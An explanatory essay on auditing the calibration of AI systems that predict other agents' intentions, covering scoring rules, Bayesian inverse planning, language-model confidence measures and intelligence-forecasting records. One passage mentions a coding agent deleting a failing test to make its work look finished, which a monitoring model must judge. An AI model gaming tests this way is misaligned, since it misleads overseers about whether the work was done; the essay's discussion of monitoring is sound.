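# Auditing AI Systems That Predict Other Agents' Intentions for Calibration

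## What calibration means when the thing predicted is an intention

An intention forecast is an AI system's estimate of what another agent intends to do, with a probability attached. The predicted agent may be a pedestrian, a government, a chatbot's user or another AI system. A calibration audit checks whether the probabilities match how often the forecasts turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a system made at 70% should be true. This is easy to check for rain, which anyone can observe, but hard for intentions, partly because auditors must settle what a forecast claimed before they can score it.

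An analyst might forecast a 70% chance that a state has decided to attack its neighbour. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored about six years of forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, and they quote a similar one, which gives a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would make "a strategic decision to launch an offensive war" within six months. Other analysts use words instead of numbers. Under the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, "likely" means anything from 55% to 80%, so it would cover the 70% forecast. A calibration audit concerns this likelihood, which the standards distinguish from the analyst's confidence in the evidence behind it and forbid analysts to put in the same sentence as that confidence.

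A reader could take the 70% as the probability that the state wants to attack, that its leaders have decided to, or that it will. Analysts can consistently give each of these a different probability. Suppose they are 95% sure that the state wants its neighbour's territory and 70% sure that its leaders have already decided to attack. They think a state that has decided has an 80% chance of attacking within the year, and that an undecided state has a 10% chance of deciding and attacking in that time. The probability of an attack within the year is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%.

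People do mix these questions up, as the argument over Taiwan shows. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in a television interview that China's president, Xi Jinping, had told the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other, the German broadcaster DW reported. Many people still took 2027 as the date of a war. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, ODNI (2026) judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, a news item for the Arms Control Association, pointed out that this contradicts the widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. The assessment is consistent with the statement itself, which was about readiness.

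The Taiwan passage in that assessment separates the questions well. Beijing wants unification and would prefer to achieve it without force. The Chinese military is developing plans and capabilities for taking the island if ordered to. ODNI judges that China's leaders have not decided to take it in 2027, and that in 2026 China will probably keep trying to set the conditions for unification short of conflict. A forecasting system asked only for "the probability that China intends to take Taiwan" could return almost any number, and the person asking would have no grounds for calling it wrong.

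### Goals, plans, intentions and actions

*Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a navigation example that is common in research on recognising agents' actions, goals and plans. Turning left is an action, the destination is the goal, and the plan is the destination together with the ordered moves that lead there. The example leaves out commitment, which most philosophers think separates an intention from a mere wish to arrive.

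The philosopher Michael Bratman did most to work out how intentions differ from desires. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that someone who knows there isn't time both to play basketball and to finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but can't rationally intend to do both. Intentions have to fit with each other and with what the agent believes, because they serve to coordinate what the agent does later with everything else it does. In Bratman's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises it, an intention controls conduct, tends not to be reconsidered, and prompts further reasoning about means. Even an agent's strongest desire may do none of these things. Intentions are also usually partial, in that the agent settles on the end and fills in the details as circumstances change.

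For an audit, a workable definition is that an agent intends an action when it has settled on doing it and is disposed to stick to that and look for the means. For a country, "settled" has to mean that whoever has the authority to order the action has decided on it. A written plan is not enough. Bratman distinguishes a plan as an abstract structure from the state of having a plan, and a general staff can hold detailed invasion plans in the first sense while nobody in the government has a plan in the second.

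An intention can be real and leave no trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. An intention can also end without any action. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque characterise an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant, and *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) applies their account to AI assistants. Our state might decide in March to attack, then call the attack off in May because its neighbour has mobilised and the attack can no longer succeed. A forecast made in April that the state had decided to attack would still have been true.

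(Some philosophers resist the picture of intention as an inner state waiting for its action. Michael Thompson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, holds that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however feebly. That would make intentions less hidden. The mental-state view is the orthodox one, though, and it is the one that an intention forecast normally presupposes: "has decided to attack" is meant to be true or false before any tank moves.)

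People often fail to do what they intend, at least in matters of health. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a finding by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to take an action fail to take it. In *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, which means that intention accounts for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. These people were reporting their own intentions about vaccination and exercise, and there is no reason to apply the 47% to government cabinets or AI systems. But the results show that the gap between intention and action can be large even when the agent has no wish to mislead anyone.

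An agent can also do something intentionally without having intended to do it, which is easier to miss. Bratman describes a player at two linked video games, one for each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and the player knows that the machines make it impossible to hit both. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one. The player hits the first target by skill, and plainly does so intentionally. If the player intended to hit it, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second, and a reasonable person has two intentions known to be incompatible. Bratman concludes that the player intended neither hit, only to try for each. The case is contrived, but governments and companies often pursue incompatible options in parallel, and an observer who sees one succeed and records it as "intended" may be wrong.

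### Scoring the probabilities

Once someone has fixed the claim, the arithmetic is standard. Each forecast has an outcome label, the answer against which the auditor scores it: 1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how AI agents estimate and report uncertainty, write the definition of calibration as

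Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every probability p that the forecaster uses,

where c is the stated probability and Y is the label. Among the claims that got 70%, in other words, 70% are true. This is a property of a set of forecasts. If the state in our example turns out never to have decided on an attack, that alone is no evidence that the 70% was miscalibrated, since three claims in ten at that level ought to be false.

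A calibration curve plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. A curve that falls below the diagonal at the high end shows overconfidence, meaning that claims made at 90%, for example, come true less than 90% of the time. Expected calibration error summarizes the curve in one number. The auditor sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts.

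Calibration leaves out something that users care about at least as much, which is whether the forecasts tell the true cases from the false ones. That is discrimination, also called resolution. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the label, takes in both, and lower is better. Mandel and Barnes give its standard decomposition:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

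To compute the terms, we group the forecasts by stated probability and write b for the base rate, the share of all claims that were true. The outcome variance, b(1 − b), depends only on the cases, so the forecaster cannot change it. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and b, weighted by group size. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted the same way.

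Suppose a system makes 100 intention forecasts and, for now, that somebody knows all the answers. The system gives 50 claims a probability of 0.9, and 40 of them are true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them are true. Half of all the claims are true, so the base rate b is 0.5 and the outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The observed frequencies in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The upper group's stated probability is off by 0.1 and the lower group's is exact, so the calibration error is half of 0.1², or 0.005. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.165. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the squared differences add up to 16.5 and dividing by 100 forecasts gives 0.165.

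Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 eliminates the calibration error and lowers the Brier score slightly, to 0.16, but the system separates the cases no better than before. An auditor with enough labels can always make this kind of correction afterward, without knowing anything about the agents. Improving discrimination, however, requires better information about who intends what.

A third forecaster is lazier. It knows that half of such claims are true, and it says 0.5 every time.

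| Forecaster | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| States 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Always states 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The lazy forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the claims it gave 50% were true. But it gives the same number to a state on the brink of war and a state with no quarrel, so its user learns nothing about any particular agent. Ranking the systems by expected calibration error alone would still put it ahead of the system that states 0.9 or 0.2, which is far more useful. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant predictors in general, and it's the main reason to distrust a report that gives only a calibration figure.

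The Brier score here is worse for the forecaster who only gives the base rate, at 0.25 against 0.165, but this comparison works only because all three forecasters faced the same cases. Most bad intentions are rare. If 2% of a chatbot's users mean harm, a system that says "2%" about everybody gets a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0196. That is much better than 0.165, even though the system doesn't distinguish between users. One remedy is to divide discrimination by the outcome variance, which gives 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36 for the first two forecasters in the table and zero for anyone who only gives the base rate.

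Another common measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The 100 forecasts above score 0.80 both before and after the repair.

Expected calibration error depends on how the forecasts are grouped into bins. If 15 of the low forecasts had come true instead of 10, the system's forecasts would have been 0.1 too high in one group and 0.1 too low in the other, for an error of 0.10. With all hundred forecasts in a single bin, the error would be zero, because the average forecast and the share of true claims would both be 0.55.

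The number of cases also matters. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time would still get 40 or fewer right out of 50 about once in forty tries, so the overconfidence in the example is probably real. A result of 8 out of 10 is the same frequency but would be very weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster does that badly about a quarter of the time. Collecting fifty comparable forecasts about pedestrians takes a few minutes with a camera, but collecting fifty about states deciding on war could take decades.

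### Where such forecasts are in use

In the everyday case of driving, a driverless car has to estimate whether a person standing at the kerb is about to step out, and revise that estimate several times a second. General-purpose video models now attempt broader predictions. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system that infers people's intentions from video without a fixed list of options, on the grounds that the set of possible human goals has no limit. This makes the system harder to audit, because an auditor can't check the calibration of a free-form answer such as "she is going to make tea" until someone turns it into a definite claim with a probability attached.

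Whether Chinese leaders plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 is a current example from military and intelligence work. ODNI's answer carries the authority of the intelligence agencies but doesn't include a probability. A language model given the same reporting would readily provide one, which makes its answer easier to audit in principle but may also make it look more exact than it is.

The question arises many times a day in content safety. Two people ask a chatbot how a certain poison works; one is writing a detective novel and the other plans to poison someone. Their words may be identical, so a filter meant to block only the second is estimating an intention, whether or not its designers describe it that way. The question also arises in the oversight of AI agents. When a coding agent deletes a failing test, a monitoring model that reads the log has to judge whether the agent misunderstood the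 task or meant to make its work look finished. It is far from obvious that "settled on doing it" means the same thing for a machine as it does for a cabinet.

All four settings can produce millions of probabilities, but labels are harder to obtain. The calibration curve, expected calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score all require knowing which claims were true. Lin and colleagues list missing labels as a limitation even for ordinary AI agents, where the question is only whether a step in a task was correct and the answer is often unavailable while the task is still running. With intentions, the answer may never become available. Suppose the car assigned an 80% probability to the pedestrian's intending to cross, and she stayed on the kerb. The video shows that she didn't cross, but it would look the same whether she intended to cross and changed her mind when she saw the car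 or was just waiting for a friend.

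## How systems infer intentions, and what behaviour leaves undecided

The woman's behaviour at the kerb gives some evidence of her intentions. She probably means to cross if she walked straight to the crossing and is watching the traffic, but probably doesn't if she is leaning on a lamp post with her back to the road. Such judgements take theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way for machines to handle the uncertainty involved. These methods start with what an agent did and infer which goals would have made it sensible.

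### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, worked out a version that later researchers still build on. The observer starts with a list of goals that the agent might have and a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the agent has done anything. The observer also needs an action model, which gives the probability that an agent with a certain goal would take each of the actions open to it. Bayes' rule combines them:

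P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal on the list, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The usual action model assumes that agents are rational, but noisily so:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

In Baker and colleagues' experiments, dots moved through simple mazes with three marked goals. Every step carried a small penalty, so a step was worth more if it left a shorter route to the goal. The parameter β describes how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β hardly ever makes a mistake.

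Suppose an agent in a corridor wants to reach either end A or end B, and the observer considers the two equally likely. At each step the agent can move towards A or towards B, and a step towards its own goal is worth 1 more to it than a step away. If β = 1, an agent that wants A steps towards A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and an agent that wants B does so about 27% of the time. Each step towards A multiplies the odds in favour of A by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.7. If the first three steps are all towards A, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the observer assigns a probability of about 95% to the agent wanting A.

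But the agent may be less reliable than the observer thinks, with β = 0.3. Such agents step towards their goal only 57% of the time, so each step multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or 1.35, and three steps towards A bring them to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. If the observer watches many such agents, 71% of those that start with three steps towards A will want A, but the observer will have given each of them a 95% chance of wanting it. The observer does the Bayesian arithmetic correctly, so its overconfidence comes entirely from overestimating the agents' reliability.

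Mistakes in the prior or in the list of goals can do as much damage. The same three steps give very different probabilities for A under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the goals | Probability of A if β = 1 | Probability of A if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely beforehand | 95% | 71% |
| Only one agent in ten wants A | 69% | 21% |
| A third goal, C, lies in the same direction as A, and all three are equally likely | 49% | 42% |

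Researchers often choose a prior for convenience. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) starts with equal probabilities because the viewer of an animation knows nothing yet about the characters, while *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives higher probability to goals that are easier to reach. Neither prior is a measured base rate. An observer who started from even odds of war for every troop movement would forecast far too many wars. The error in the third row is worse in one respect, because watching the agent walk further in the same direction would never reveal it. An observer who left C off the list would say 95% where 49% is right.

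A wrong β is easier to catch, because an auditor can compare predicted actions with observed ones without knowing what any of the agents wanted. The observer who assumes β = 1 expects a fourth step towards A with probability 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 71%, but these agents take it only 53% of the time.

An observer can also estimate the agent's reliability along with its goal. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, do this for moving targets such as drones, using a parameter α that corresponds to β. In one simulation the true α was 2, and methods that assumed 8 made overconfident predictions. Across 500 random simulated trajectories, however, allowing the goal to change helped more than estimating α. A baseline with a fixed α and a fixed goal gave the true goal an average probability of 0.17. Estimating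 α alone gave 0.16, allowing only the goal to change gave 0.31, and doing both gave 0.34. A method that assumes a fixed goal can't tell a new goal from erratic movement, so its estimate of α goes wrong whenever the goal changes.

β doesn't cover every kind of mistake. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), the standard action model accounts only for slips in individual actions, so it should explain mistaken goals and plans less well than a model of agents with limited capacity to plan. If a traveller misreads the departure board and walks directly to the wrong platform, the calculation will assign a probability close to 1 to their wanting the train there. Other agents mislead on purpose. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* describes a method for choosing animated characters' movements by what a viewer will infer from them, and anyone who wants to deceive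 an observer can choose their actions the same way. Skilled opponents in games, who model the observer in turn, are the extreme case.

Baker and colleagues found that their best model's probabilities closely matched the ratings of people who watched the same dots. The match is good evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated, because both the probabilities and the ratings could be overconfident.

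### Which of a language model's probabilities to score

Programmers used to write the list of goals and the action model by hand. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of Bayesian methods because it restricts their use with open-ended instructions in ordinary language. Language models can now do some of this work. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that has to work out what its human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the partner would do under each candidate design, then compares these predictions with the partner's actions to produce a probability for each design. Nobody sets β in such a system, but the comparisons still contain an implicit assumption about how reliably people pursue their goals, which an auditor can't read off.

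Often someone asks a language model whether the state has decided to attack its neighbour, without any Bayesian calculation. The simplest way to get a probability from the model is to ask for a percentage. Another is to make it answer T or F and look up the probability it assigned to each of those tokens (the units of text it produces). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares these two methods with the model's choice of words, such as "probably", and with how often it gives the same answer in ten attempts.

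An auditor can also infer a model's belief from its actions. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the state attacks costs 60 cents, and the model has $100 and instructions to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. If the model assigns probability p to an attack and the contract's price is q, it should spend a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its money on the contract. A model that spends $25 is therefore acting as if p = 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%.

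Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had seven models bet in this way on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each model's probabilities, both as stated numbers and from its tokens, then showed it the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its own probability favoured, and some of the stronger models, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not. Nearly all the models chose the right side when the bet was on a coin toss, so inability to do the sums doesn't explain the mismatch. Moving towards the market price after seeing it might be sensible, but would only make a model's bet smaller, not switch its side. Each model's bets under two different payoff rules correlated at about 90%, which suggests that the bets weren't random but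 reflected something other than the probability the model had given.

Across all their experiments, Pal and colleagues found that the models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an average expected calibration error of 0.127 compared with 0.428. But the models acted less consistently with the stated numbers than with the token probabilities.

Even one of these readings can give very different results depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to quiz questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 when the prompt was just the question, and 0.732 when it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The ranking of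 the answers changed too, and the AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases. Someone could therefore make stated confidence look better or worse than token probability at picking out the right answers by choosing the prompt.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that replacing a prompt with an equivalent one moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, found that stated and internal confidence agree only weakly from case to case. One possible explanation is that stated confidence reflects how firmly the model has settled on its answer, as the title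 of Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests.

Another of Kim and Kang's results is more worrying for intention forecasts, which usually start from a claim that somebody else wrote. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the models assigned correct answers a probability just 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong ones.

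None of this research tested intention forecasts specifically, and most of the models are weaker than today's best, so the figures may not apply to current systems that predict intentions. An auditor of those systems still faces the problem that different measures of confidence can disagree. Suppose that, for each of a set of claims, a model states a confidence of 70%, gives the token T a probability of 90%, and makes bets that imply a probability of 40%. If 70% of the claims are true, the model is perfectly calibrated by its stated confidence, overconfident by its token probability, and underconfident by its bets. The auditor therefore has to decide which measure of confidence to use, and the exact prompt, before scoring anything. Otherwise, the system's developer can pick the most flattering combination afterwards.

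The best measure of confidence to audit is the one that people or software will rely on. Kim and Kang recommend measuring confidence under the prompt that the system will use in practice. If an analyst will see a percentage on a screen, the auditor should score that percentage. If the system blocks users automatically, the percentage it would state if asked matters only if it determines whom the system blocks. Pal and colleagues also want evaluators to check that a model's actions fit its stated confidence. They doubt that any of these measures captures the model's "true" belief, and suggest that the model may have no fixed inner confidence to measure. There is a similar doubt about whether the agents these models forecast have fixed intentions.

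### Different goals, same behaviour

A system could predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without determining the agent's goal. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination, which their model represents with a low β. She may have changed her goal, or she may have completed a subgoal, such as posting a letter, and be rushing off to do the next thing. All three explanations can fit the same path.

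Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, show that many rewards fit the behaviour even if the observer knows that the agent behaves optimally and knows what it would do in every situation. For example, every action is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so indifference is compatible with any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This is a reasonable convention, but it isn't evidence about what the agent wants.

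More varied observations can help. In some of Baker and colleagues' mazes, the shortest routes to two goals were nearly the same until the dot passed an obstacle, and its next step then made the destination much clearer. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for agents that choose noisily, much as in the model above. An observer who sees such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward, up to a constant. But the observer has to know the agent's decision rule, which is how it chooses actions based on what it wants.

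*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without that knowledge, no number of environments is enough. In the corridor, an agent that wants A and has β = 1 steps towards A 73% of the time. So does an agent that wants B and has β = −1, which means that it favours the worse action for its own goal. In any environment, reversing both what an agent wants and how it chooses leaves its behaviour unchanged. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the reversed agent, because the two reversals add almost nothing to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption that observation alone can't supply, such as that agents mostly do what serves their goals.

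Suppose two forecasters watch this agent. One is certain that it wants A, the other is certain that it wants B, and each assumes the value of β that fits the agent's behaviour. Both predict each step towards A with 73% probability, so they are both perfectly calibrated and get the same Brier score, even though they disagree about the goal.

The same behaviour can often be explained by different goals, even if we rule out the implausible case of a general staff that consistently works against its own aims. When a state holds large exercises near its neighbour's border, its leaders may want to intimidate the neighbour and have judged correctly how the exercises will look. Or they may only want to reassure their own public, and have misjudged how the exercises will look. Two analysts could hold these opposing views and predict the next exercise equally well. *Strong implication of preference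 uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the Occam's razor paper, compares such cases with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The choice between explanations of a state's goals can matter a great deal, because a government that wants to calm its neighbour needs to know what the neighbour is after.

### Whether there is a fact to find

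Bratman treats an intention as a real state of the agent. On this account, leaders who want to intimidate and leaders who want to reassure are in different states, even if analysts can't tell them apart from what they observe. The minutes of a meeting may one day show which intention the leaders had, but a forecast of that intention can be true even if nobody is ever able to score it.

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having an intention is largely a matter of being an agent whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. To take this stance is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it would want and believe in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Baker and colleagues present inverse planning as a precise, probabilistic form of this idea. The stance largely rules out the agent with β = −1 because it assumes rationality from the start, which is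 the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. But where two rational interpretations predict all of an agent's behaviour equally well, Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact to decide between them. An auditor who takes this view has less reason to worry about hidden intentions, because identifying an agent's intentions correctly is mostly a matter of predicting its behaviour well.

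Dennett's view is especially attractive for machines. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, distinguish an agent's own intention from the one observers attribute to it, and remark that nobody knows whether behaviour learned by trial and error contains an intention at all. Formal definitions of an AI system's intention try to settle this. In one of their simulations, the experimenters at least knew that they had trained the agent to collect pears. The agent first moved towards some apples, and their model of an observer's beliefs rated apples the more likely goal until the agent turned away.

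*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), from the US Army War College, raises a more practical objection. It borrows a distinction from economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct one. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, and Pfaff thinks the usual measures of reliability work reasonably well for it. Predicting enemy intent is a mystery, and Pfaff lists calibration among the indicators that are "least helpful" for such forecasts, whose truth nobody can know in advance and people may dispute afterwards. Pfaff argues that commanders should instead ask about "fit", meaning whether the people and machines together represent the situation well, produce plausible explanations of it, and revise them as feedback comes in.

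Pfaff is right that the outcome can be a poor measure of the reasoning, since a plan can succeed by luck and the best available plan can fail. Pfaff also cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it, and a good calibration score would not prevent that. But Pfaff's category of mysteries is too broad, because it takes in questions that can't be answered in advance but can be checked afterwards, such as whether the enemy will attack before Friday. Judging explanations by fit also still requires scoring, because feedback can improve an explanation only if events can count for or against it. Pfaff's own example, that predators need only catch enough of their prey to survive, is about a success rate.

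One reply to Pfaff is that auditors can still score the observable consequences of an intention forecast. Yin and colleagues do this when they compare the positions their method predicts with where the target goes. They also check the probability the method gives to the target's true goal, which they know only because they ran the simulation. An analyst who thinks a state has decided to attack should expect different signs, such as field hospitals near the border or cancelled military leave, from an analyst who doesn't. A record of how such predictions turn out shows whether the analyst's probabilities deserve any trust.

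This reply works for forecasts of consequences, but their calibration doesn't always show that the estimates of intention behind them are calibrated. The analysts in the earlier example were 70% sure that the state had decided to attack. They gave an 80% chance of an attack within the year if it had and 10% if it hadn't, which made 59% overall. Other analysts might be 90% sure of the decision and put those chances at 64% and 14%, which also makes 59% (0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.59). If both groups make many forecasts like this and attacks follow in 59% of cases, both have perfectly calibrated forecasts of attack, but at least one group is wrong about how often states had decided to attack.

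## Scoring intention forecasts against later events

The simplest way to score an intention forecast is to wait and see what the predicted agent does. The auditor takes an observable event, such as an attack, a vote or a purchase, as a proxy outcome and scores it in place of the intention. Intelligence researchers and forecasting tournaments have used this method for years. Their calibration results range from excellent to very poor, largely because they differed in what they scored and what they left out.

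### From a judgement to a question

No later event could settle the claim that a state has decided to attack its neighbour. A forecasting tournament would replace it with a question that has a deadline and a resolution rule, which fixes what counts as a yes and who decides. The question might be whether the state's ground forces will enter its neighbour's internationally recognised territory before 1 July, according to at least two of three named news agencies. On 1 July, people who disagree about the state's motives should still be able to agree on the answer. But the question no longer mentions a decision, so a lost patrol that crossed the border would count as a yes, while a deliberate missile strike alone would count as a no.

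The best-known questions of this kind come from a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes three years of the tournament from the perspective of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA wanted questions that mattered to US policy, had unambiguous resolution criteria and would usually resolve within a year. It avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. Two of the questions were whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 and whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Both answers depend on what people decide, and those decisions end in dated public acts.

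Of the 344 questions, 72 were conditional. One asked whether North Korea would carry out another successful nuclear detonation before March 2014 if a UN sanctions committee added names to its list, and whether it would do so if the committee added none. Forecasters answered both halves, but the researchers could score only the half whose condition came true.

Without a resolution rule, even experts may be unable to say whether a forecast came true. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) scored ten published analyses, including the key judgements of two US National Intelligence Estimates. One estimate judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers inferred similar probabilities from the text, between 70% and 85%, so the wording conveyed the likelihood fairly well. The researchers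 then asked two experts, who had not seen the forecast, whether the claim had turned out to be true. One rated it definitely false and the other couldn't answer, and it is hard to say what makes a driver "major".

A clear rule doesn't help if it tests something other than the claim. The Canadian forecast quoted earlier put the chance of a decision on offensive war within six months at 1 in 10. If the six months pass peacefully, a coder who goes by events will mark the claim false, and the forecast will add only 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. But if one of the governments decided on war in the second month and changed its mind in the fourth, the claim was true and the forecast should add 0.9² = 0.81. The coder would also miss a decision made in the fifth month to attack in the ninth, unless someone reopened the case afterwards.

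This kind of mismatch can make good forecasts look overconfident. Suppose the analysts in the running example are right about the chances of an attack (80% from a state that has decided on one, 10% from any other), and their probabilities of a decision are perfectly calibrated. Of the states they give a 70% chance of having decided, 59% will attack, as before. Of those they give a 10% chance, 17% will attack (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). An auditor who scored the probabilities of a decision against attacks would find the high ones too high and the low ones too low, and would call the analysts overconfident, even though all of the apparent error comes from using attacks as the label for decisions.

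### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a number from 0/10 to 10/10. Managers reviewed the forecasts, and outside experts later coded the outcomes.

The 1,514 scored forecasts were very good. The analysts were on the right side of even odds for 94% of them, and the AUROC was 0.940. The Brier score was 0.074, which equals the outcome variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The square root of the calibration error gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

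Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. The mismatch between decisions and events can't explain this underconfidence, since in the example above it shifts the curve toward overconfidence.

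Underconfidence is easy to correct after the fact. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ),

which moves probabilities away from 50% when a is greater than 1. The best value was 2.2. It cut the calibration error to 0.0018 and the typical gap to 4.2 points, or 4.6 points after rounding to the numbers on the analysts' own scale. The researchers chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the correction might work less well on new ones. They also advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

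The war forecast shows another drawback. The formula turns its 10% into 0.8%, which rounds to 0 on the analysts' scale, so the recalibrated forecast would be that there was no chance of either country deciding on war. That correction may be good on average for all the claims the analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance, but a government would be unwise to plan on it here.

The 1,514 forecasts are what remained of 3,881 judgements:

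| Step | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Without explanatory judgements (25%) and conditional forecasts (15%) | 2,315 |
| Without forecasts that had no number (about 16% of the rest) | 1,943 |
| Without ambiguous outcomes (about 20% of the rest) | 1,562 |
| Without team forecasts and cases with missing data | 1,514 |

The study therefore scored 39% of the judgements. The rest probably include many of those about intentions, because explanatory judgements and conditional forecasts were not given numbers. An explanatory judgement concerns the likely cause of a past or current event, such as the claim that a state is holding exercises to intimidate its neighbour. A conditional forecast might claim that a government will restart its nuclear programme if sanctions tighten.

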